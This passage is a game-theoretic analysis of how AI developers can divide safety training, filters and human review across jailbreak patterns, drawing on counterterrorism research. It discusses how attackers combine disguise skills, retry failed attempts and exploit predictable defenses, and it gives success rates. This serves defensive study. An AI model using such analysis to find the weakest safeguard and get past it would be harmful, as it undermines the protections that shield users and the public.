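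Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games with Multiple Attack Technologies*, gave the attacker a choice of methods as well as targets. Their terrorist group has a conventional mode of attack and a more efficient one, such as suicide attacks, which it can use only in whole units. Jailbreakers have a similar choice, since they can send the same harmful request in a copied prompt, which takes little effort, or a custom one, which takes much more. A developer who measures only the copied prompts leaves out one of the attacker's methods.

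### Whether the attacker's gain is the defender's loss

Most of the simple results above assume a zero-sum game. To test the assumption, the developer can estimate, for each pattern, how much a success is worth to the attacker and how much harm it does. If the two values are roughly proportional across patterns, a zero-sum model is good enough.

Over-refusal violates the zero-sum assumption, but this matters little. The number of legitimate requests a model refuses depends on how the developer trained it, not on which pattern an attacker picks. So the attacker's best response stays the same, and the developer can add the harm from over-refusal to the harm from attacks and minimize the total as if the game were zero-sum.

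Misjudging the game is more serious when the two sides value the targets differently. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard protects three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, but catching the attacker there is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the defender. Covering each target a third of the time minimizes the attacker's best chance of success. But to maximize its own guaranteed payoff, the defender should cover the targets with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which yield an average of 6/11 wherever the attacker strikes. In a zero-sum game, the same strategy would achieve both aims.

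The three-pattern example becomes a game of this kind if answers obtained through multi-turn escalation are four times as harmful as the others. Some attackers want any forbidden answer and use whichever pattern works most often, while others want to do the most harm. The developer compares two allocations, counting a multi-turn success as 4 points of harm and any other success as 1.

| Units | Harm per 100 attempts, attacker wants any answer | Harm per 100 attempts, attacker wants the most harm |
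|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 40 |

With the first allocation, encoded text and multi-turn escalation both succeed 20% of the time, so an attacker who wants any answer may use either, and the harm depends on which one he chooses. With the second, he uses role-play, which succeeds 30% of the time but does less harm. The first allocation keeps the attacker's success rate lowest, but the second limits the harm whatever the attacker wants, so a developer who knows little about attackers' aims should probably choose the second.

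In a Stackelberg game, the defender has to know what the attacker values, but the attacker only has to observe the defense. In a simultaneous game, the attacker also has to know what the defender values in order to predict the defense. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this assumption much harder to justify in practice and suggest that this may be why real security systems use the Stackelberg model.

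### Attackers who combine patterns

All these games start from a fixed list of patterns or targets. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who lengthen the list by combining methods. A skill in this game is a way to disguise a request, such as role-play, metaphor or a hypothetical scenario, so it is close to an attack pattern. The attacker starts with a harmful intent, drawn from a distribution he doesn't control, and disguises it with a combination of *k* skills. The model answers, and a filter reads both the prompt and the answer and blocks the exchange if it detects the intent. The attacker scores 1 if the exchange gets through and 0 otherwise, and the defender tries to keep that score low.

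The defender divides a budget *c* over all pairs of intent and combination. In the simplest version, effort on one pair does not protect any other, and the chance that the filter catches a pair equals the effort spent on it, up to 1. The attacker then uses the least protected combination for his intent. This is a zero-sum Stackelberg game, with the defender moving first.

If the defender has total effort *c*, there are *N* combinations, and the most common intent has probability *p*, the attacker's success rate in equilibrium is 1 − *cp*/*N*. To protect an intent, the defender has to spread effort evenly over all *N* combinations, because the attacker would use any that received less. Putting all the effort into one intent therefore catches only a share *c*/*N* of the attempts at it. The defender does best to put all the effort into the most common intent. For a given total effort and number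 of intents, the attacker does best when all intents are equally common.

With ten skills, there are 10 single skills, 45 pairs and 120 triples. If the defender has 5 units of effort and faces ten equally common intents, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time with single skills, 98.9% with pairs and 99.6% with triples. The number of combinations grows much faster than any realistic budget, and Wu and colleagues conclude that increasing the defender's capacity alone isn't enough.

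This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that protection doesn't carry over. The general version of their game includes a table of how much defending against one combination helps against another. If protection carried over fully, one unit would protect an intent against every combination, five units would protect five of the ten intents, and the attacker would succeed only 50% of the time, however many skills he combined. Real defenses lie between no carryover and full carryover. The classifier that Peng and colleagues trained on one example per attack strategy carried much of its protection over to unseen variants, though these were variants of known attacks rather than new combinations.

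Combining skills also has a disadvantage for the attacker, since a heavily disguised request may get a less useful answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and include it in an extended version of the game. Their experiments suggest that the attacker's advantage grows slowly in practice. Against GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, protected by a filter, 20% of attempts got through and produced an answer of some use when the attacker could choose from two skills, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Allowing pairs of skills raised this only to 50%. Another language model judged the answers' usefulness and agreed with human raters 89% of the time.

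They propose misleading the attacker about where the weak points are. For a chosen combination, the system appears to accept harmful requests but returns harmless, uninformative answers. An attacker testing many combinations believes he has found a weakness and concentrates on it, so the defender can concentrate there too. In the example with five units and ten intents, the attacker's success rate falls to 50%, the same as with full carry-over, because the number of combinations no longer matters.

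Wu and colleagues prove that this defense is optimal within their theoretical model, and report that it substantially reduced the success of their own attack on every model they tested. The proof assumes that the attacker believes the false signal. An attacker who checks whether the answers are any good would learn to ignore the signal. This check is easier for computer code, which the attacker can run, than for a chemical procedure, where a false step might go unnoticed. The defense could also give misleading answers to honest users whose requests look harmful, which the theoretical model doesn't count as a drawback.

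### Matching the situation to a game

A developer will often need more than one of these models, for example a Stackelberg game for safety training and a security game for human review.

| Situation | Game | What the defender should do |
|---|---|---|
| People make requests without reacting to the defense | None; ordinary optimization | Reduce the average failure rate in the log |
| Attackers test a released model and use the pattern that works best | Zero-sum Stackelberg game | Use the minimax allocation |
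| Reviewers can check only some patterns at a time, and attackers may learn how often they check each | Security game | Randomize the checks |
| Both sides divide budgets, and the larger effort wins each pattern | Colonel Blotto, or General Lotto if budgets hold only on average | Randomize the division and keep the result hidden |
| One success with any pattern does the full harm | Weakest-link game | Reduce the chance of any success, and consider defenses that don't work pattern by pattern |
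| Attackers value successes differently from the harm they do | Stackelberg game that is not zero-sum | Estimate attackers' aims separately, and check the allocation against other possible aims |
| Attackers combine patterns, and protection carries over poorly | Compositional-skills game | Look for defenses that carry over; mislead attackers only if they can't easily check the answers |

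## Computing how much effort each pattern should get

When attackers can test a released model, the developer wants the minimax allocation, which makes the attackers' best option as poor as possible. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, suggested the same criterion for protecting sites against terrorists whose intentions are unknown. The calculation uses each pattern's harm, starting success rate and effort curve, and can be done by hand for three patterns.

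### Lowering the highest pattern first

Let *hᵢ* be the harm done by one success with pattern *i*, and *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*) its success rate after *xᵢ* units of effort. An attempt with that pattern does expected harm of *hᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*). A developer with *B* units has to

minimize the largest *hᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*), subject to *x₁* + … + *xₙ* = *B* and every *xᵢ* ≥ 0.

Suppose some division of effort solves this problem, and call its largest value *v*. If a pattern received effort but had a value below *v*, the developer could move a little of that effort to the patterns at *v* and lower the maximum. So every pattern that gets effort must have a value of exactly *v*, and every other pattern must be at or below *v*.

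Conversely, if every funded pattern is at *v* and the others are at or below it, no other division is better, because lowering the maximum below *v* would take more effort on every funded pattern and the budget is already used up.

This argument requires that the developer can divide effort finely, that more effort on a pattern always lowers its success rate at least slightly, and that work on one pattern has no effect on the others. Real training often violates the last condition through spillover, and the allocation then needs correcting.

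The argument also suggests that the developer should start with the pattern that has the highest expected harm and reduce that harm until it equals the next highest, then reduce both together until they equal the third, and continue until the budget runs out. In the running example, all successes do equal harm, so only the success rates matter.

| Step | Total units used | Role-play | Encoded text | Multi-turn escalation |
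|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Lower role-play to 40% | 0.58 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Lower role-play and encoded text to 20% | 2.58 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Lower all three until the budget is gone | 3 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Role-play gets 1.72 units, encoded text 1.14 and multi-turn escalation 0.14. The best division in whole units (2, 1 and 0) left attackers a best rate of 20%, so allowing fractional units lowers that rate by a little under 2 percentage points.

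Under the halving rule, the common level can also be computed directly as the geometric mean of the funded patterns' starting rates, halved *B*/*m* times, where *m* is the number of funded patterns. Here the cube root of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 is 0.363, and one halving gives 0.182.

With a smaller budget of 2 units, role-play would get 1.29, encoded text 0.71 and multi-turn escalation nothing. Role-play and encoded text would both stop at 24.5%, above the 20% for undefended multi-turn escalation. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) gives the corresponding condition for security games. The attacker's payoff *v* alone determines the coverage of every target. The defender can make all targets equally unattractive only if *v* is no higher than the payoff from the least valuable target when it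 is unprotected.

Harm weights change the starting levels but not the method. If a success with multi-turn escalation does four times as much harm as a success with either other pattern, the starting levels are 60 points per 100 attempts for role-play, 40 for encoded text and 80 for multi-turn escalation. The defender then puts 1.06 of the 3 units into role-play, 0.47 into encoded text and 1.47 into multi-turn escalation, which brings every pattern to 28.8 points. At that level, multi-turn escalation succeeds 7.2% of the time, but attackers who want to do the most harm gain nothing by switching to another pattern.

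Real patterns also respond to effort at different speeds. If each unit of effort leaves a fraction *rᵢ* of a pattern's successes, bringing that pattern down to *v* takes ln(*hᵢpᵢ*/*v*) / ln(1/*rᵢ*) units, where *pᵢ* is its starting success rate. If the curves are measured and have no formula, the developer can guess *v*, read the effort each pattern needs off its curve, and add up the results. If the total is over budget, the guess was too low.

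Suppose each unit of effort spent on role-play leaves 70% of its successes instead of 50%, while the other two patterns still follow the halving rule. Role-play's share rises from 1.72 to 2.37 units, encoded text gets the remaining 0.63, and both end at a 25.8% success rate. So a pattern that responds poorly to training gets more effort, whereas a manager who funds the project with the quickest progress would give it less.

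### Comparison with a plan based on past attacks

Suppose the developer has a log in which 70% of attempts used role-play, 20% encoded text and 10% multi-turn escalation, and expects future attackers to use the same mix. The natural aim is then to minimize the average success rate over that mix.

The Gibbs lemma describes the solution. When a fixed total is divided among several uses to maximize the sum of the benefits, every use that gets a share has the same marginal benefit (the gain from a little more), and no other use has a higher one.

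Under the halving rule, a little more effort removes the same proportion of any pattern's remaining successes. The marginal benefit of effort is therefore proportional to the pattern's current contribution to the average, which is its share of attempts times its success rate. At the start, role-play contributes 42 points (70% of 60), encoded text 8 and multi-turn escalation 2. The same procedure as before applies to these contributions. Lowering role-play from 42 points to 8 takes 2.39 units, and splitting the remaining 0.61 equally between role-play and encoded text lowers each to 6.5 points. The final division is 2.70 units for role-play, 0.30 for encoded text and 0 for multi-turn escalation.

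The two rules have the same form, but the minimax rule equalizes what an attacker can get from each funded pattern, while the Gibbs lemma equalizes what the defender gains from the next bit of effort on each. In the running example, both rules give the same plan if attackers use all three patterns equally often. That even mix is also the attackers' equilibrium strategy. The developer can't improve on the minimax plan against it, and no attacker gains by switching patterns when every pattern is at 18.2%.

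The table compares the two plans with the best whole-unit plan. The last column is the success rate of an attacker who finds the best remaining pattern.

| Plan (units) | Role-play | Encoded text | Multi-turn escalation | Average over the past mix | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (1.72, 1.14, 0.14) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Based on the log (2.70, 0.30, 0) | 9.3% | 32.4% | 20% | 15.0% | 32.4% |
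| Whole units (2, 1, 0) | 15% | 20% | 20% | 16.5% | 20% |

Under the minimax plan, attackers' expected success rate is 18.2% regardless of how many adapt. Under the log-based plan, it is 15.0% if none adapt (3.2 points lower than minimax) and rises linearly to 32.4% if all switch to encoded text (14.2 points higher). Minimax is therefore the better of these two plans if more than about 18% of attackers adapt.

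The developer can also choose a plan in between. The whole-unit plan beats both of the others if between 11% and 48% of attackers adapt. If more than about 52% adapt, no division of the 3 units gives attackers a lower expected success rate than minimax does.

These percentages count every successful attack equally. If a success by an adaptive attacker does five times as much harm as one by a non-adaptive attacker, minimax does better than the log-based plan once only about 4% of attackers adapt.

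### Attackers who try every pattern

An attacker who needs only one success may try all three patterns. If he tries each once and the attempts are independent, he has a 45.2% chance of getting through at least once under the minimax plan (1 − 0.818³) and a 50.9% chance under the log-based plan.

Equal rates are the best the developer can do against him. Every unit halves one of the three success rates, so however the developer divides the 3 units, the product of the rates is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 / 8, or 0.006. If two patterns have unequal rates *a* and *b*, the chance of blocking both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which equals 1 − (*a* + *b*) + *ab*. Moving effort between them until their rates are equal leaves *ab* the same but reduces *a* + *b*, so the chance of blocking both goes up. Under the log-based plan, for instance, role-play and encoded text have rates of 9.3% and 32.4%, for a sum of 41.7%.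 The same effort could bring both to 17.3%, for a sum of 34.6%. The developer can keep improving the defense this way until all three rates are equal.

This result depends on each unit of effort removing the same proportion of successes from every pattern. When the patterns respond differently, the developer should equalize ln(1/*rᵢ*) times the odds of success, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A pattern that responds half as well should end up with twice the odds. In the variation where each unit leaves 70% of role-play's successes, the developer should reduce role-play's success rate to about 31% and the others to 19%, for a 54.7% chance of at least one success. The minimax plan for that case gives 55.9%, only 1.2 percentage points higher.

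The assumption of independence matters less. In the extreme case where the same few requests get through whichever pattern is used, the chance of at least one success equals the highest of the three rates. Minimax is then the best plan because it minimizes the highest rate, at 18.2% against 32.4%.

### Defending sites against terrorists

Much of this theory comes from work on counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States had to divide security money among very many possible targets. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) derives the best allocation, and a way of finding it, in four situations. In the baseline case, resources spent on one site have no effect on any other, as in the derivation above. In the other three, the defender can also buy protection for all sites at once, such as border defense or intelligence, faces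 a threat that is only partly strategic, or doesn't know which targets the terrorists prefer. Powell's example of a partly strategic threat is disease, since the same public health spending guards against both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. A developer whose users include both adaptive attackers and people pasting in old prompts is in a similar position.

In an earlier paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell argued that the Department of Homeland Security's approach to risk management did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could badly misallocate resources as a result. A standard risk analysis multiplies the probability of an attack on a site by its chance of success and its consequences. If the analyst keeps the probability of attack fixed while the defenses change, the method amounts to the log-based plan.

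The minimax calculation assumes that the defender knows what attackers value, or that they want to do as much harm as possible. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) instead assumes that the defender has only a probability distribution over how much the attacker values each site. The attacker knows his own values, sees the defenses, and strikes the site where its value to him times the chance of success is highest. The defender picks the allocation with the lowest expected loss. Because each extra dollar spent on a site reduces the attacker's chance of success by less than the one before, the defender has no reason to randomize. Bier (2005) had already explained the model and its policy consequences in a report with the same title.

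A defender who is uncertain about the attacker has a reason to hedge by spreading effort across targets. Earlier game models mostly advised defenders to put everything into the few most valuable or most vulnerable sites. Bier thought this unrealistic because nobody would spend the whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack would be, when terrorists may not have access to the virus.

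It can still be best to leave a site unprotected, even if an attack there is certain to succeed. Bier found this more likely when the budget is small and the sites differ widely in value. The minimax plan can also leave a pattern undefended. If the running example had a fourth pattern that worked every time but produced answers only 15% as harmful as the others, its level would be 15 points per 100 attempts, below the common level of 18.2, so the pattern would get no effort. The developer would have to accept a jailbreak that always works, which may be hard to justify publicly.

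Political pressure pushes defenders the other way, toward spreading effort across every target. Bier cites a formula that guaranteed every American state 0.75% of the federal money for terrorism preparedness, so Wyoming got more per person than New York. A developer who trains equally against every pattern on the list makes the same choice, which in the running example leaves role-play at 30%.

Bier and her colleagues also found that a site can be too secure. Suppose each answer obtained through multi-turn escalation does four points of harm, each answer obtained through other patterns does one, and the developer can't lower multi-turn escalation's success rate below 20%. Attackers don't care how harmful an answer is, so they use whichever pattern succeeds most often. If role-play and encoded text both succeed 25% of the time, attackers use them and do 25 points of harm per 100 attempts.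 If the developer then works harder and gets both down to 18%, attackers switch to multi-turn escalation and do 80 points of harm, so the developer would have done better to leave the extra effort unused. Bier remarks that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defense is working, because the defense has steered attackers away from worse targets.

A developer should be careful with this idea because it requires leaving a weakness open on purpose and knowing what attackers want. People who want the most harmful answers would use multi-turn escalation under either plan. The idea is more useful as a check. Before strengthening a pattern, the developer can ask which pattern attackers will move to and how much harm they can do with it.

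The same effect can make separate defenders put too much effort into protection. When each site has its own owner, protecting one site moves attackers toward the others, whose owners respond by adding protection. Bier calls this a security race, and finds that one defender in charge of all the sites does better overall. An AI company could start such a race internally by making one team responsible for attacks that use role-play and another for attacks that use encoded text, and judging each team by the number of incidents with its own pattern. Either team could then improve its record by moving attackers to the other team's pattern.

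Long lists are a more serious problem. In Bier's model, as the number of identical sites grows, a defender who can choose how much to spend eventually does best to protect none of them. If the budget is instead fixed at 3 units, and the developer divides it equally among 30 patterns that each succeed 40% of the time, each rate drops only to 37.3%. Bier concludes that a defender with many valuable targets must either concentrate on those most likely to be attacked or make attacking less worthwhile in general.

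She represents the second option with an opportunity cost, the payoff below which an attacker does something else. Suppose everyone gives up on a model when no pattern succeeds more than 20% of the time. Bringing all three patterns to 20% takes 2.58 units, so 3 units are enough to deter everyone. If attackers give up only below 15%, deterring them takes 3.83 units, which is more than the developer has. If they give up below 60%, almost no effort is needed. The effort worth putting into defense therefore rises and then falls as the attacker's opportunity cost increases. It rises at first because deterrence comes within reach, and falls later because few attacks remain to be deterred. Jailbreakers can usually retry for almost nothing, so their opportunity cost is probably low unless the developer bans accounts or limits access.

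Some of the model's assumptions fit jailbreaking imperfectly. It excludes attackers who prefer the best-defended target, such as hackers who break into secure systems for the challenge, and some jailbreakers surely have the same motive. It also excludes attackers who learn from the allocation itself. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) analyzes a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are vulnerable. The attacker may then infer that a site is weak from its extra protection. This is less of a concern for a released AI model, which attackers can test anyway.

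The third assumption is that each success rate depends only on the defender's effort. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* models attackers who choose how much effort to make, and stronger defenses can lead them to increase or reduce that effort. If attackers respond to better training by writing more careful prompts, the measured effort curve overstates what the training achieves.

Iqbal and colleagues show that the rule of equal levels can also fail when a successful attack removes the target. An attacker may then spare a target to exploit it later, and the defender sometimes does best to leave part of the budget unused. Something similar may happen with jailbreaks. Using an unknown pattern risks revealing it to the developer, who can then train against it, so an attacker may save it for a request that matters to him.

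### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Minimax is designed for an attacker who knows every success rate and always makes the best choice. Few real attackers are like that, so minimax may put effort into patterns they rarely use when that effort could have stopped the attempts they actually make.

Shan and Zhuang (2013) measured the loss from each kind of mistake in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*. In their model, the attacker is strategic with some probability and otherwise picks targets at fixed odds, regardless of the defenses. An attack's chance of success falls exponentially with defensive spending, as in the running example. They used estimated property losses for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, the 2004 total of a federal grant program for cities.

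In one of their cases, every $69 million spent on a city halves the chance of a successful attack there. A non-strategic attacker strikes New York or Chicago with equal probability, so a defender who is sure of facing one spends everything on those two cities and expects to lose $7.5 million. But a strategic attacker would strike San Francisco, which this plan leaves unprotected, and do $57 million of damage. A defender who assumes a strategic attacker protects six cities and expects to lose $20.9 million against either kind. The second plan is better unless the attacker is more than 73% likely to be non-strategic.

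That threshold was the lowest in their main comparison. Other assumptions about the attacker and the effect of spending gave thresholds of up to 100%. When they varied the budget from nothing to $2 billion, the threshold never fell below 58%. In the running example, it is 82%. Knowing the true odds also helped surprisingly little. With an even chance of either kind of attacker, the best possible plan in the New York and Chicago case had an expected loss of $20.5 million, only 2% less than the plan for a fully strategic attacker.

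Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, used a different simplification, in which the attacker responds to the defense but doesn't plan ahead. The attacker can take any of several paths to a central computer system. Each path has a series of controls, such as a firewall, a password check and a virus scanner, and he has to get through all of them on one path. A failed attempt usually makes the next attempt on the same control less likely to succeed. The defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls, and the attacker's payoff shrinks the longer he takes.

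The best attacker switches paths as his attempts fail. In a simple example, two paths each have one control, with equal delays. An attack on path A succeeds 80% of the time on the first attempt but 60% on the second, while an attack on path B succeeds 70% of the time. He tries path A first and switches to path B if he fails. When each path has several controls, he also has to consider the controls beyond the next one. His best strategy uses the Gittins index, a score for each path that combines the chance of success with the time needed. He can calculate a path's score without looking at the other paths, and at each step he attacks the path with the highest score.

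A greedy attacker reacts to the defense but looks only at the next attempt, picking the control with the best chance after allowing for delay. Ling and colleagues prove that when a defense is designed for greedy attackers, there is no limit on how much the best attacker can gain from that mistake.

In simulations on randomly generated networks with eight paths and moderate time pressure, a defender who prepared for a greedy attacker expected him to get a payoff of 0.34, where 1 would be an immediate success. The best attacker got 0.82 against this defense and 0.57 against one designed for him. Across the 15 settings tabulated for one type of control, designing for the best attacker cut his payoff by 17% to 62%. In every setting, the defender who assumed a greedy attacker also greatly overestimated the strength of the defense.

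This is good evidence against planning for a simple attacker just because real attackers seem simple, but it comes from artificial networks with known probabilities. Part of the gap could also be due to poor optimization, since the method used to prepare for greedy attackers may not find the best defense against them. Much of the attacker's advantage also comes from the layers. The paper shows that when each path has one control, delays are equal and success rates fall after each failure, an attacker needs no planning and can just try whatever is most likely to work. A chatbot with only safety training is closer to that case, while one that also has separate filters on requests and answers is closer to the layered networks.

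The objection is stronger when the list of patterns is long. Suppose ten patterns all succeed 40% of the time, every attempt in the log used the same one, and the developer has 3 units. The log-based plan puts all 3 units into that pattern and lowers its success rate to 5%, while the others stay at 40%. The minimax plan spreads the units evenly and lowers all ten to 32.5%, which is better only if more than about 79% of attackers adapt. Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that in extreme cases their threshold can fall below one half, making the log-based plan better even if most attackers are strategic.

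Even then, adaptive attackers succeed less often against minimax, 32.5% of the time instead of 40%. The developer has to decide whether that 7.5-point reduction is worth letting through far more copied prompts. It probably is if the copied prompts mostly yield insults and the adaptive attackers are after weapons.

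## Randomizing when only some patterns can be guarded at a time

In the minimax calculation, the developer can split effort as finely as it likes. But when a reviewer can watch only one kind of conversation at a time, the developer can only set the probability that the reviewer watches each kind.

A security game describes this situation. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, give every target four payoffs, one for each player if the attacker strikes while a guard is there and one for each if he strikes while no guard is there. They use these numbers as an example:

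| | Guarded | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If a guard is present with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40*c* and the defender's is −20 + 25*c*. At *c* = 0.75, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, but the defender still expects to lose 1.25.

Four numbers per target are enough only if guarding one target does not affect attacks on another. This assumption is reasonable for airport terminals, but less so when a reviewer learns from role-play conversations how to recognize encoded ones.

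### Finding the best odds

Kiekintveld and colleagues' fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, works when a guard always helps the defender and always hurts the attacker at the target he strikes. It applies the rule of equal levels to probabilities. Write *U* for what the attacker gets from a target without a guard and *C* for what he gets from it with one. Lowering his expected payoff there to *v* takes a guard with probability (*U* − *v*)/(*U* − *C*). The algorithm has four steps:

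1. Rank the targets by *U* and start a group that contains only the top one.
2. Compute how much more guarding it would take to lower every target in the group to the *U* of the next target on the list.
3. If the defender has that much left, spend it, add the next target to the group and return to step 2.
4. If not, divide what is left among the targets in the group in proportion to 1/(*U* − *C*), so that their payoffs fall together.

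Suppose one reviewer has to cover three attack patterns but can't watch for all of them at once. An attempt does no harm if the reviewer is watching for the pattern it uses. Otherwise it always succeeds, doing 10 points of harm if it uses role-play, 6 if it uses encoded text and 2 if it uses multi-turn escalation. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The group starts with role-play alone. Lowering role-play's expected yield from 10 points to 6 takes 40% of the reviewer's time, at which point encoded text joins the group. Lowering both to 2 would take another 107%, but only 60% remains. That 60% is split between role-play and encoded text in the ratio of 1/10 to 1/6, which gives them 22.5% and 37.5%. The reviewer therefore watches role-play with probability 0.625 and encoded text with probability 0.375. Either pattern then yields an expected 3.75 points. The reviewer never watches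 multi-turn escalation, because it yields only 2 points even when unwatched.

| Reviewer's schedule | Attacker's best pattern | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always role-play | Encoded text | 6 |
| Each pattern a third of the time | Role-play | 6.67 |
| In proportion to harm | Role-play | 4.44 |
| ORIGAMI | Role-play or encoded text | 3.75 |

Randomly choosing which patterns to guard, with equal odds, is worse here than following a fixed schedule that everyone knows. The benefit of randomizing comes from using the right odds, and setting them roughly in proportion to the harm each pattern can cause gives most of that benefit.

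ORIGAMI also stops if some target needs a guard all the time. Suppose the reviewer reads conversations after the model has answered. If the reviewer catches a role-play attacker, the attacker keeps an answer worth 10 points to him but loses an account worth 3, so *C* is 7. Lowering his payoff to 6 would require guarding role-play with probability 1.33, which is impossible. If the other patterns are unchanged, the reviewer should watch role-play all the time, and the attacker gets 7.

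The condition that guards always hurt the attacker can also fail in the games Iqbal and colleagues studied, because a guarded target survives and can be attacked later.

With several guards, the developer has to turn the probabilities into a schedule. Two reviewers in the example should watch role-play 87% of the time, encoded text 78% and multi-turn escalation 35%, which lowers the harm to 1.3 points. They can watch role-play and encoded text on 65% of days, role-play and multi-turn escalation on 22%, and encoded text and multi-turn escalation on 13%. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that a schedule matching the probabilities always exists if any guard can cover any target.

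Working with probabilities instead of complete schedules makes large problems manageable. Earlier methods listed every possible assignment of guards to targets. The dogs at Los Angeles airport could be assigned to its terminals in only about 800 ways, but 10 guards can be assigned to 100 targets in 17 trillion ways. In games with 20 targets and 5 guards, the fastest earlier algorithm took almost five minutes on average, while one of the team's new algorithms took two thousandths of a second.

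Restrictions on what a guard can cover make the problem harder. If one guard can watch either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, no schedule can cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and leave target 2 uncovered. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) proved in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* that some problems of this kind can be solved quickly and that others are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A developer with a dozen patterns and a few reviewers, some of whom read only certain languages, is unlikely to have a problem too large to solve quickly.

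### Airports, flights and ports

American security agencies have used randomized schedules for years. ARMOR scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, IRIS assigned air marshals to flights, and PROTECT scheduled Coast Guard patrols. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, the Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, then extended it to Los Angeles and Long Beach. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success.

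CREATE (2023), a center at the University of Southern California that studies the economics of terrorism, estimated what the three systems were worth:

| System | Cost (2017 dollars) | Median net benefit | Benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | 304 |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | 51 |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | 28 |

These numbers come from models. Nobody can count the attacks that a patrol schedule deterred, and Farrow and von Winterfeldt warn in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) that data are sparse and estimates of security benefits are very uncertain. CREATE also has a stake in the result. *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems* (2009), an early study in this line of research, acknowledges funding from the Department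 of Homeland Security through the same center.

The deployments are good evidence that agencies can compute and follow these schedules and found them useful enough to expand, but weak evidence about how many attacks the schedules prevented.

### Attackers who can try again

An attacker at an airport usually gets one attempt and can't try again if a guard catches him, but a chatbot user whose attack fails can send another message a few seconds later.

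Suppose the guard in the example is an automatic check that is too resource-intensive to run for more than one pattern per request, and the system picks the pattern at random for each request. A role-play attempt gets through with probability 0.375. If failed attempts carry no penalty, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.625⁵, or 90.5%, for an expected harm of about 9 points. The odds that were best against a single attempt are therefore worse here than always checking role-play, which would have led attackers to use encoded text and do 6 points of harm.

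Choosing new odds hardly helps against an attacker who puts all his tries into one pattern and stops at the first success. The best possible odds limit the expected harm to 3.75 points with one try and 5.38 with two. With five tries, the expected harm is 5.999 points, practically the same as the 6 points under the fixed schedule.

Drawing once a day doesn't solve the problem either. Role-play would fail every time on a day when the system is checking for it, but the attacker can learn this from one failure and switch to encoded text. Trying role-play first therefore gives him an expected harm of 7.5 points (0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6).

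Randomizing therefore works only if attempts are limited, punished or use up the attacker's resources. Suppose the attacker loses 10.7 points each time the guard catches an attempt. If the guard watches role-play 48% of the time, encoded text 36% and multi-turn escalation 16%, the attacker's expected gain per attempt is zero whichever pattern he uses, so making more attempts doesn't help him. The penalty here has to be slightly larger than the most valuable prize.

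A ban falls far short of that if a new account is free and takes a minute to open. It comes closer if accounts require payment or proof of identity, or if the developer shares its evidence with the police. But reviewers make mistakes, and the heavier the penalty, the more a mistake hurts an honest user. The penalty also works only on attackers who fear it, and someone using a stolen account loses very little when the developer closes it.

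### Drawing the model at random

A developer can also randomize the defense itself by keeping two classifiers with different weaknesses and picking one with equal probability for each request. An attack that fools only one of them then works half the time, whereas an attack that fools a single fixed classifier works every time. Randomizing does not help against an attack that fools both. Even an attack that fools only one has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries if the attacker can retry without penalty.

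Theorists have studied randomized defense mostly with image classifiers, which an attacker fools by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. *Randomization Matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) proves that its version of the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium if neither side can randomize, and that under mild conditions a randomized classifier can outperform any fixed one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) shows that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomize.

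Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that earlier tests had made randomized mixtures of classifiers look safer than they were, because the attack researchers normally used was poorly suited to them. Against a better attack, the mixtures were more vulnerable than single classifiers with standard adversarial training. The theorems are still correct because they concern the best possible mixture, and the mixtures people had trained were far from it.

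### Auditing data and testing models

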